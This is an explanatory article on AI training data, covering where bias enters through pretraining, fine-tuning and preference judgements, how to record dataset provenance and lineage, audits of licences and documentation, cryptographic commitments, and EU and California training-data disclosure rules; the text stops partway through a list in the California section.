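# Training data in AI alignment: recording where they come from, whose views they represent, and when to correct or refuse them

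## How training data enter a model and where bias comes in

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. The data include web pages, books, computer code, example answers written by people, ratings that compare answers, and a growing amount of text from other models. The choice of data determines most of what the model can do and many of the values its answers express. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, therefore includes a lot of work on data: recording where they came from (their provenance), finding out whose language and views they contain, and deciding what to do about the patterns found.

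People who discuss training data use the word "bias" for at least half a dozen different faults, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Data enter a model in stages, and knowing those stages helps to tell the faults apart.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples, producing what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a base model. With text, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which documents its process in unusual detail in *K2-Horizon* (2026), trained four of its six models on a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The team had 753 billion tokens of French text and 84 billion of Hindi, though Hindi has more speakers. A gap like that can leave a model weaker in Hindi and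 less familiar with what people write in it. The team chose the proportions of web text, mathematics, code and other data by forecasting scores on 13 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. None of these benchmarks measures whose views the corpus represents, so a corpus skewed toward some people's views could still have scored well.

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on demonstrations, each a request paired with a good reply. This stage seems to fix many of the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two public datasets, asked them 550 value-laden questions at intervals during training, and used GPT-4o to class each answer as support, neutral or oppose. On immigration, training on WildChat, a set of real conversations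 with a chatbot, raised one small Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and most of that shift came in the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed and that of support for immigration rose by 0.15. WildChat likely had this effect because its replies come from GPT-3.5, which tended towards neutral, refusal-style answers. A developer who picks the dataset for its realistic questions also gets that style of answer.

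Developers now deliberately use models to write many of the demonstrations. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For the reasoning version, the developers assembled about 2.3 million demonstrations, with replies largely from other reasoning models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

Preference data are judgements of which of two or more answers is better. The standard way to use them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes in four steps. First, annotators (the people who label or compare data) rank several outputs. The developer combines the rankings if more than one person judged the same output. A separate reward model then learns from the rankings to score any output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model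 so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they depend just as much on who made the comparisons.

A little arithmetic shows how. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that an annotator prefers X to Y is

σ(r(X) − r(Y)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where r is the reward score. Suppose 80% of the judgements favour X. The formula fits best when r(X) − r(Y) = ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. In the idealised account of the last step that Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, training multiplies the model's old probability of each answer by e^(β·r) and rescales, where β sets how hard training pushes towards reward. The odds of X against Y then grow fourfold at β = 1 and sixteenfold at β = 2. A model that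 began with even odds would end up giving X about 94% of the time, on a question where one judge in five disagreed. And if the developer first boils the judgements down to a majority label, which is current practice according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the dissenting fifth disappears before training starts.

The preference stage also carries over biases from earlier stages, because developers build reward models from existing language models. Christian and colleagues used ten leading reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about attachment, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. When the researchers trained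 their own reward models on identical preference data, the gap narrowed, but closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. One-word answers are a limited measure of values, and the models in the training experiment were small. Still, an auditor could not have explained the difference by inspecting only the preference data.

It is less clear how much preference training can shift the stances a model learns from demonstrations. Bhatia and colleagues found that it usually changed them little, since the chosen and rejected answers in a standard dataset express much the same values. There were notable exceptions, such as the algorithm SimPO, which raised support on the climate-change questions by 0.27. Preference training did reshape the model's stances when the preference data were built to contrast values.

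Feedback described as "human" may also involve no human choice. In the preference data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as "preferred" and answers from a Qwen model about a fiftieth of the size as "rejected". Training on these pairs improved reasoning, as intended, but it also teaches the model to write more like the larger Qwen model, with whatever views come with that. For mathematics and code, developers often use an automatic check of the answer as the reward. Bias then comes mostly from which tasks they chose and what the check counts as success.

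Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model wrote, now enter at every stage. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic. They include solutions to some 250 million mathematics problems, which the team generated with other companies' models and did not check against reference answers. The team argues that a solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of tokens of sound working, so the few bad tokens amount to ordinary noise. That is reasonable for random errors, but not for a slant that the writing model repeats from document to document, because more data then reinforce the slant. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that synthetic data also give the new model a second layer of unknown sources, the data on which the writing model was trained.

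### Why the choice of people is an alignment question

The 80% in the arithmetic above is specific to one set of annotators. Different annotators would produce a different figure, which would change everything that depends on it. A model trained to satisfy "human preferences" learns the preferences of the people the developer sampled, as they expressed them under the developer's instructions.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is open about whose views shaped the model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. It usually had only one contractor judge each comparison. The contractors followed the researchers' written instructions and were hired partly because they had agreed with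 the researchers on a screening task. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whose waiting list had started with OpenAI employees. The paper concludes that the model was aligned to one specific group for one application, and it does not claim that this was the right group. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), had already said that labelers should include people the model will affect, though its own labelers skewed White and American.

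Such choices affect the reward models. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the opinions that reward models favour with those of demographic groups, and found that the models match several groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Prompting the models towards a given group's preferences was not enough to fix these problems.

Coyne argues that whether an unrepresentative sample is a fault depends on the annotators' role. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, and then a small, well-trained team is the right choice. They may supply evidence, in which case a medical question calls for experts and a question about what a community finds offensive calls for a cross-section of that community. Or they may have some authority over the system, as a "mini-legislature", but they can claim that authority only if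 they are a random or representative selection. The InstructGPT screening fits the first role. It becomes a problem when a developer recruits a team for that role and presents the outcome as what humans prefer.

Better sampling does not remove disagreement between people. The InstructGPT researchers thought it impossible to train one system that matches everyone's preferences at once. A developer can use a representative sample to see how people's views differ, but someone must still decide how the model should handle those differences.

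### Sources of harm

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019, revised 2021) begins with two hypothetical colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker builds a model to select laboratory technicians, using résumés and past human ratings, and it gives women lower scores. He also adds more examples of women, but the model doesn't improve because the human ratings were biased against women and the new examples have the same bias. Both colleagues would have said that their data were biased. The framework replaces that description with seven sources of harm.

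Historical bias already exists in the world, so even accurate data reproduce it. Models that learn word associations from news and web text link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men because people have written about these jobs that way.

Representation bias is a systematic difference between the people or views in a dataset and those in its target population, the people it should represent. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it did worse on pictures of bridegrooms from Pakistan or India. Suresh and Guttag use the term more broadly, to include a badly chosen target population and a group so small that even a perfect sample contains too few of its members to learn from.

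With measurement bias, the data include the right people, but the recorded label is a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure. Arrests, the usual example, are a proxy for crime that overstates it where police patrol more heavily. Preference judgements are also a proxy, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* questions whether annotators' responses reflect stable preferences.

Aggregation bias arises when one model is used for groups to whom the same input means different things. Researchers who studied tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired members of the community to interpret the tweets, and some phrases that looked aggressive turned out to be a local rapper's lyrics. Using a single reward score carries the same risk when annotators disagree along group lines.

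The remaining sources lie further from the data, though they change what a given dataset does:

- Learning bias comes from modelling choices. When engineers shrink a model to save memory, for instance, it tends to lose what it learned from rare examples first.
- Evaluation bias comes from unrepresentative tests. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks, so software that failed on them still scored well.
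- Deployment bias comes from using a model for something other than its purpose, as when courts use a tool for predicting reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

The scheme helps match remedies to causes. Creating a dataset involves sampling, which picks cases from a population, and measurement, which turns what one cares about into recorded features and labels. Collecting more data in the same way changes only the sample, so it can fix representation bias, as it did for the heart-attack model, but it can't fix a bad label.

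### Statistical bias, unfairness and the possible responses

In statistics, a sample is biased when its distribution differs systematically from that of the population it should describe. This is a factual matter, and one can measure it once the population is specified. Whether a pattern is unfair is a judgement about how things ought to be, so statistical bias and unfairness can each occur without the other. In 2018, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies, and Suresh and Guttag (2019) ask in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, the earlier version of their paper, whether an image search for "CEO" should show that proportion. Showing 5% would involve no statistical bias, but people may still object that it reinforces a stereotype. Conversely, a developer who deliberately oversamples a small group so that the model works for its members introduces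 a statistical bias that may well be fair. There are several formal criteria of fairness, and statistics cannot determine which one to use.

A developer who finds a pattern in training data can keep the data, correct them or refuse them. Keeping them needs a reason too. The K2 Team kept its flawed mathematics solutions because it judged that the sound steps outweighed the errors. Correction means keeping the data but changing their weight, labels, context or balance. For example, the InstructGPT researchers suggested giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. Refusal means declining to train on data or removing them first, usually with a filter, which is a rule or classifier that determines what stays. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out demonstrations with unclear licences or an excess of "Chinese political values reflected in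 reasoning chains". Their list of filters includes no other country's political values. That may well be sensible given where several of the models that wrote the replies came from, but it is still a choice about values. The developer's response belongs in the dataset's documentation, and finding out what a refusal does to a model requires experiments on filtered corpora.

### A three-country example

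In a hypothetical case, a developer has 10,000 preference judgements from annotators in three countries and intends the model for users in those countries. On one class of questions, the annotators choose between answer X and answer Y.

| Country | Preference judgements | Share of intended users | Annotators who prefer X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 40% | 70% |
| B | 2,000 | 30% | 50% |
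| C | 1,000 | 30% | 20% |

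## Recording where data came from

Facts about where data came from have to be recorded while someone still knows them. If nobody had kept the country column in the table above, the developer would have 10,000 judgements, 61% of them in favour of X, and no way to find out that seven in ten came from one country. Testing the finished model would not help much. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports from earlier research that statistical methods can neither reliably confirm nor rule out that a particular record was in the training data.

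A provenance record holds those facts for one dataset. Lineage is the part of the record that tracks how the dataset was copied, filtered and merged, and what data models generated from it.

### The fields of a record

The record starts with where the data came from and when it was collected. For web text, that means the addresses, the collection dates, and the name and version of the crawler (the program that downloads the pages), because two versions may skip different sites or extract different text from the same page. Many developers use a crawl from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes regular snapshots of the web, in which case the record also includes the snapshot's name. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) asks for both the date of collection and the date of writing, since a recent crawl may consist of old news articles. Sources also change, and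 Hohensinner and colleagues note that earlier versions can become inaccessible, so a saved copy is a better record than a link alone.

The people who wrote the text and the people who compiled it are usually different, and they need separate entries. Licence and consent also need separate entries. A licence sets out the copyright owner's terms for reuse. Consent concerns what the collector told the people whose words or details are in the data, what they agreed to and whether they can withdraw. A forum post may carry an open licence even though its writer never imagined a chatbot learning from it. The licence entry should also make clear whether the terms cover the data or only the code that came with it, because people often confuse the two.

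Recording why the data were originally collected helps later users judge whether they suit a new purpose. For example, judgements about which summary is more accurate are poor evidence of which reply is kinder. The record should also list the processing steps in order, with the tool used, its version, its settings and the number of items it removed. Gebru and colleagues also ask whether the creators kept the raw data, without which nobody can undo a step later.

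For labels and preference data, the record needs to include the annotators' instructions word for word. Without OpenAI's instructions and screening task, for instance, a reader could mistake the InstructGPT ratings for purely personal taste. The record should also cover how the developer recruited the annotators, how many judged each item, and what they were paid and on what basis, since annotators paid by the item have a reason to hurry.

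A record of synthetic data should include the exact version of the generating model, the prompts, the date, and the terms on which the model's owner lets people use its output. Developers often leave out the version. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) lists the models behind synthetic text datasets, and the most common entry is "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15.0%. OpenAI has used that name for many different models, so the entry doesn't identify which one generated the data.

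The last two fields are the known gaps and a maintainer who can answer questions, fix errors and handle requests for removal. Writing "unknown" where that is true is clearer than leaving a blank, which could mean either that nobody knows or that nobody asked. The data statement for *DaN+* (2021), a Danish dataset for recognising names in text, lists the gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status of its social media writers as unknown, but gives the age range, ethnicity and native languages of its four annotators.

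Here is how the fields might look for two invented sources, a gardening forum and the judgements from country C in the earlier example.

| Field | Web source | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Gardening forum text, 1.2 | Country C preferences, 1.0 |
| Source | All public threads on one forum, posts from 2009 to 2025 | 1,000 comparisons, one judgement each |
| Collection dates | 3–9 March 2026 | 11–22 May 2026 |
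| Collection tool | In-house crawler 4.1 | Web form 2.0, answers in random order |
| Creators | Writers: about 6,200 forum members. Compiler: data team | Annotators: 50 adults, through one agency. Compiler: feedback team |
| Licence and consent | Forum terms allow reuse with credit (copy saved). Nobody asked the members | Contract gives the developer all rights. Annotators agreed to AI training and could withdraw until release |
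| Original purpose | Advice between hobby gardeners | Choosing the more helpful of two replies |
| Processing | Removal of duplicates (41,000 posts to 33,500), then of e-mail addresses (script 0.9). Raw copy kept | Removal of 38 judgements that took under five seconds (1,038 to 1,000). Raw copy kept |
| Instructions and pay | Not applicable | Guidelines, version 5, attached. $14 an hour |
| Generating model | Unknown. No check for machine-written posts | Both replies from in-house model, checkpoint 7. Prompts attached |
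| Known gaps | Age and country of members unknown | 44 of the 50 annotators live in the capital |
| Maintainer | Name and address | Name and address |

Given the entry about the capital, the earlier table's finding that 20% of country C's annotators preferred X may reflect the views of people in only one city.

### Choosing a format

Several groups have published lists of what to record about a dataset, and the lists differ mainly in what they leave out. Gebru and colleagues borrowed the datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a description of its operating characteristics and recommended uses. Their questions cover the life of a dataset, from motivation through composition, collection, preprocessing, uses and distribution to maintenance. They include who funded the work, what crowdworkers earned and whether the people in the data can revoke consent. Gebru and colleagues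 don't want the answers automated, because the questions are partly meant to make creators think. But they state that datasheets are not intended for tracking provenance or versions, or as proof of what a dataset contains. A compiler can fill in a good datasheet for a merged corpus and still say little about the datasets that went into it.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) introduced a format specifically for language data, with much more detail about people. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) wrote the current version, *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, which recommends describing the language variety as precisely as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California". It suggests recording age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and first language, both for the people whose language is in the dataset and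 for the annotators, including whoever developed the annotation guidelines. The list of annotator details does not include pay. If people have not described themselves, the guide recommends estimating these details from studies of the wider population, such as surveys of Wikipedia editors, rather than guessing from names. For wholly synthetic text, it calls for the demographics of the people in the generator's training data "if available", which they rarely are for a commercial model.

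In 2022, researchers at Google proposed Data Cards, which are structured summaries of datasets for readers with different levels of expertise. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, has standards for businesses that buy or exchange data. These standards focus on source, provenance and permitted use, so they are more useful to a purchasing department than to someone trying to find out whose views a dataset contains.

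Croissant is a machine-readable format for dataset metadata. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, requires a few facts, including the dataset's name, description, licence, creator, publication date and files. Version 1.1 adds a standard vocabulary for stating which dataset another derives from, what process produced it and who was responsible, down to the level of a single label. The specification only recommends this part, so a valid Croissant file may record no provenance beyond the creator's name. When MLCommons (2026) announced the new version, it counted 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata. Most of those files must predate the provenance features, so the count is evidence that the format is popular, not that the datasets' origins are on record.

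The formats conflict on how to record annotators' demographics, which matters for preference data. An example in the Croissant specification attaches the annotator's gender and age to every label, but McMillan-Major and Bender recommend giving demographics only for the dataset as a whole, to protect privacy. A developer who later wants to give country C more weight needs demographics linked to each label. The sensible compromise is to publish the totals and keep the linked records under restricted access, with code numbers in place of names. To combine the formats, a developer can answer the datasheet's questions about collection and the data statement's questions about people, then record the answers in Croissant wherever it has a field for them.

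### How complete and accurate existing records are

The best-known check of dataset licences is the first audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets. They gathered every licence listed on GitHub (a site for sharing code), on Hugging Face (the main site for sharing models and datasets), on the research index Papers with Code and in the original papers. Then they looked for licences that each dataset's creators had given to the data and sorted the results by permitted use, using the strictest licence if they found several.

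The three sites listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The auditors' search reduced that to 30%. The sites were also too permissive about 16% to 29% of the datasets, but this overlaps with the first figure because it includes datasets that had restrictive terms and no licence listed on the site. Hugging Face marked 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The auditors agreed about 176, found no licence for the data in 164, and found non-commercial or academic-only terms for the remaining 122. Contributors had often mistaken a licence on code for one on data. The auditors counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. This is debatable, because those terms are a contract and may not bind a third party who only downloads the dataset.

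The Initiative's second audit compared the licences of 3,916 text, speech and video datasets with the terms of their sources. By volume, 21% of the text had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% had at least one source with a non-commercial restriction, often because a model with restrictive terms had generated some of the text. So even a correctly copied licence may grant permissions that the dataset's compiler had no right to give. Longpre and colleagues do not say how far developers should follow source terms, which may depend on the jurisdiction and the use.

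Licences are recorded more often than many other details about a dataset. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025), which first appeared in 2023, checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four sites. Some 95% of the pages listed tasks for which people had used the data, but only 19% gave the period of collection, 8% had any information on the people who collected the data and their pay, and 2% warned against particular uses. None had information about managing older versions. On two of the sites, where the standard metadata include a licence, every page had licence information, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. People apparently fill in the fields they see on the upload form, so a company could improve its records a good deal by changing its own form.

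Two other studies from around the same time looked at dataset cards, the description pages on Hugging Face. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 17% of 321 cards included information on how the dataset was made. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) covered 7,433 cards and found that all the recommended sections were complete for 86.0% of the hundred most downloaded datasets, but for only 7.9% of datasets with no downloads.

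Recent figures on licences show little sign of improvement. In *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), 74.7% of Hugging Face datasets have no recognisable licence tag, and only 7.1% of models have a list of their training datasets. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,015 datasets that do have tags, for the MIT, Apache or BSD licences. These licences allow almost any reuse on condition that people pass on the licence text and copyright notice. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets, and only 2.3% had both text and notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the same study.

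### How lineage gets lost

Merging datasets is the easiest way to lose track of their sources. Someone pools twenty datasets and cites the collections they came in, and the next compiler cites only the pool. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the ancestry of 83 widely used datasets for fine-tuning and later training. Software agents built on language models read each dataset's page, papers and blog posts, and recorded its sources, how it was derived from each, and the supporting evidence. The agents repeated this for each source and passed doubtful cases to human experts. This produced a tree of 430 datasets, with 971 links between them.

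The tree explained some odd properties of the datasets. In open-instruct-v1, 46.48% of the examples were exact repeats because the same material had come in by more than one route. Duplication on that scale gives some writers unintended extra weight. Another dataset, Caco-1.3M, had inherited 37.95% of the problems in the mathematics test Omni-Math from its sources, so a model trained on it would get an inflated score on that test. The method depends on documentation, so it can't find undocumented sources.

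McMillan-Major and Bender advise people compiling a dataset to list only its immediate sources and link to those sources' records. This keeps each record short, but it works only if every earlier dataset has a record and the links keep working. Since many earlier datasets have no record, a developer does better to trace the full chain of sources once and store all of it.

Relicensing removes a different part of the history. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt and colleagues) followed 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no licence. Yet when the dataset had none, the model had a definite licence in 88.8% of cases, so a later user would see no sign of a problem. "Share-alike" terms, which require adaptations to keep the same licence, survived to the application in 4.7% of the chains that began with them. Permissive terms survived in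 95.1%, no doubt partly because developers choose a permissive licence by default, which happens to match the original. An earlier study by the same group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of steps from model to application dropped restrictive clauses.

These numbers are an unreliable count of broken laws. The researchers compared labels rather than legal rights, they could include only models with declared training data, and the courts have yet to settle how far a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. The numbers are a much more reliable measure of lost information. For example, Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence label. A developer who recorded the licence but not the source would have had no record that the books were pirated.

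Records of origin can also go wrong when programmers copy code from one project into another, because the copy then appears under the second project's licence. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examined The Stack v2, a large code dataset, and found that among files listed with the wrong origin, over a quarter came from a project with a different licence.

Data is hardest to trace to its source when a model generates it. A merged or relicensed dataset still contains the old text, which a search for duplicates can match to its source. A model's paraphrase may share no sentences with the examples in its prompt, even if it repeats their slant. It can't be traced to those examples unless the developer keeps them and the prompt.

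### What hashes, signatures and proofs can establish

Cryptography can protect a record against later tampering. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file changes the number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. If the record includes the hash, a later user can check that their file is the one the record describes. The hash helps only if the user makes this check. In the opening example of the Croissant specification, the values in the SHA-256 fields are 32 characters long, half the proper length. This hardly matters in an illustration, but a program that checked only whether the field was filled in would accept them.

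A signed manifest is a list of files, their hashes and statements about them, with a digital signature that anyone can check. The signature proves that the holder of the signing key vouched for exactly this list and that nobody has altered it since. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends hashes or signatures at several points along the data's route. A mismatch then also shows between which two points the data changed.

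A developer can also commit to a dataset without publishing it. The developer hashes every item, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root of a Merkle tree. Publishing the root fixes the contents of the whole set. To prove that her judgement is among the 10,000 in the set, an annotator needs at most 14 more hashes from the developer, because 2^14 is 16,384. She can then use them to recompute the root.

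Akgül and colleagues propose a protocol that also connects the data to a model. The developer first commits to the data and to a manifest of sources, licences and processing steps. After fine-tuning, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify, without seeing the data, that the released model was made from a named public model using the committed data and the declared training procedure. The proof can also cover quotas, such as a limit on the share of data from one source. The system handles only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights, and the paper reports that proving each training step takes 17 to 31 seconds of computation.

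If the developer in the three-country example had generated country C's 1,000 judgements with a language model and recorded them as the work of 50 people, the hashes would still match, the signature would be valid and the proof would verify. Cryptography can show that certain data went into training, but not that the developer described them honestly. A proof that starts from a public base model also doesn't cover the pretraining data. To check the description, an auditor needs evidence from outside the file, such as payment records, interviews with a few annotators or a fresh download of some of the pages.

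### Logging decisions as they happen

Even an honest developer may leave a misleading record by writing it at the end of a project. Suppose a team tries three settings for a quality filter, keeps the one that gives the best benchmark score, and months later writes that it "set the threshold to ensure high quality". That sentence isn't quite false, but it makes an ad hoc choice look like a principled one.

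The designers of the formats saw part of this problem. Gebru and colleagues ask creators to read all the questions before collecting any data and to answer them stage by stage. McMillan-Major and Bender warn that people forget the reasons for their decisions by the time they publish. They recommend writing a draft before collection begins, revising it often, and holding a mock interview in which an outsider asks a team member the questions. These steps help against forgetting but do less to counter the wish to look systematic.

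A decision log helps with that. Whenever the team makes a choice that affects which data go in, or how much they count, someone adds a dated entry with the options, the choice, the reason, the number of items affected and any results the team had already seen. Nobody edits old entries, and corrections go in as new ones. For the preference data in the sample record, an entry might read:

> On 25 May 2026, we removed the 38 judgements that took under five seconds. We also tried a ten-second cutoff, which would have removed 190, many of them on easy questions. No reward model has been trained yet. The feedback team lead made the decision.

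The remark about the reward model shows that the team did not pick the limit to improve a score. Publishing a hash of the log every week would let an outsider confirm later that the entry was that old. A person can still record a false reason on the day, but it is harder to invent one that fits results nobody has seen yet.

Keeping logs takes time and can also create legal risk. Mahari and colleagues name copyright scrutiny as one reason developers avoid acknowledging their sources, and people who expect lawyers to read their notes will write less in them. A team may therefore keep the full log private and publish a shorter record, as far as disclosure law allows. The private log is still useful. For a filter like Olmo 3's, which removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, it would contain the number of examples removed, whether anyone had tried the same test on other countries'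 politics, and why the team went no further.

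## What developers must disclose, and what they have disclosed

A developer that keeps a full private record of its training data still has to decide how much of that record to publish. The European Union and California now require at least a public summary, and many large companies have responded with as little detail as they can.

### The European summary of training content

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 53(1)(d) requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duty began in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained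 the power to enforce it with fines. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began.

The template sorts data by the route they took to the developer.

| Part of the template | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| General information | Company and contact, exact model versions, any model it builds on, date of EU release, types of data and their approximate size |
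| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, and a description of the rest |
| Private datasets from others | Whether rights holders licensed them, and a general description of other private data |
| Crawled websites | Names of the crawlers, period of collection, and the domains that supplied the most content (in principle the top 10%) |
| User data | Whether the company trained on what people typed into the model or its other services |
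| Synthetic and other data | Whether a model generated training data, and which model |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and to remove illegal content |

Even a perfect summary describes the corpus only in outline. An author can't look up a particular book in it.

### How complete the summaries are

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin collect and grade these summaries. In *Methodology*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe 242 questions, most of them about a single field of the template. One question is whether the company has given contact details, and another is whether those details are more specific than its general address. Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score.

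Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, depending on how much a missing answer would matter. If a section had only two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, a summary that satisfied only the heavier one would score 96% (25 out of 26), while satisfying only the lighter one would score 4%. An A+ requires at least 95%, a C+ 60%, a C 50% and a D+ 40%. Anything under 25% is an F.

The researchers chose the weights by discussion, a process they call subjective, so the difference between a C and a C+ deserves little attention. They also assume that a statement is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it. A company could therefore earn a high grade with an account that is clear and complete but false.

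In AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published five days after enforcement began, the typical grade was a C for transparency and lower for usefulness. The group's running list, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, of which 64 have grades. It also names 46 models that seem to need a summary and have none that the group could find. These are some of the grades:

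| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
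| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Eleven of the 64 summaries score B+ or better for usefulness, and 27 score D+ or worse. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scores above C+ on either measure. Open projects do much better. Pleias, which ranks highest, makes small models and has less to describe, but the Swiss project's summary for Apertus is also good, even though the model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so a large corpus doesn't prevent a good summary. Microsoft got an F for Phi-4, but the model came out in December 2024 and its summary isn't due until 2027.

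The count of 46 missing summaries is less certain than the grades. Fourteen of those models are Google's, and a company may sometimes use one summary for a model and the models derived from it, so the true number could be lower. For instance, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL accepts that this could be lawful if Luna is the base model for Sol and the two do not differ significantly. The true number could also be higher, because the list leaves out Moonshot's Kimi models entirely, which are among the strongest that anyone can download.

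The researchers' notes from August explain the middling grades. Most companies named Common Crawl as a source without naming the snapshot. No company listed the websites it had crawled, although the template explicitly calls for domains, and some, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers. Google described whole families of models in one document. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain measure against illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it did. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, not with its model documentation.

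The table below sets weak entries, modelled on these faults, beside stronger ones from an invented developer.

| Item | Weak entry | Strong entry |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | "The Pro family" | Pro 2.1, which builds on Pro 2.0 (summary linked) |
| Public datasets | "Common Crawl" | Common Crawl, December 2025 snapshot (linked) |
| Websites crawled | "Publicly available sites" | Attached list of domains, in order of volume |
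| Crawler | No entry | ExampleBot 4.1, with instructions for blocking it |
| Collection dates | "Some data up to May 2026" | 3 March to 9 May 2026 |
| Illegal content | "We may use filters" | Filter run on 12 May 2026, 212 pages removed |
| Synthetic data | "Some synthetic data" | 2 million mathematics solutions from in-house model, checkpoint 7 |

The strong column isn't much longer than the weak one, but only the strong column gives publishers and site owners information they can act on. A publisher can search the December snapshot for its own pages, and a site owner can block ExampleBot.

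### California's twelve topics

AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI that people in California can use, whether or not they pay for it. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law reaches back to systems released since January 2022 and has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models. It does exempt some security, aviation and federal defence systems. Before releasing or substantially updating any other system, the developer must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets on its website. The summary has to address at least these topics:

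1. the sources or owners of the datasets
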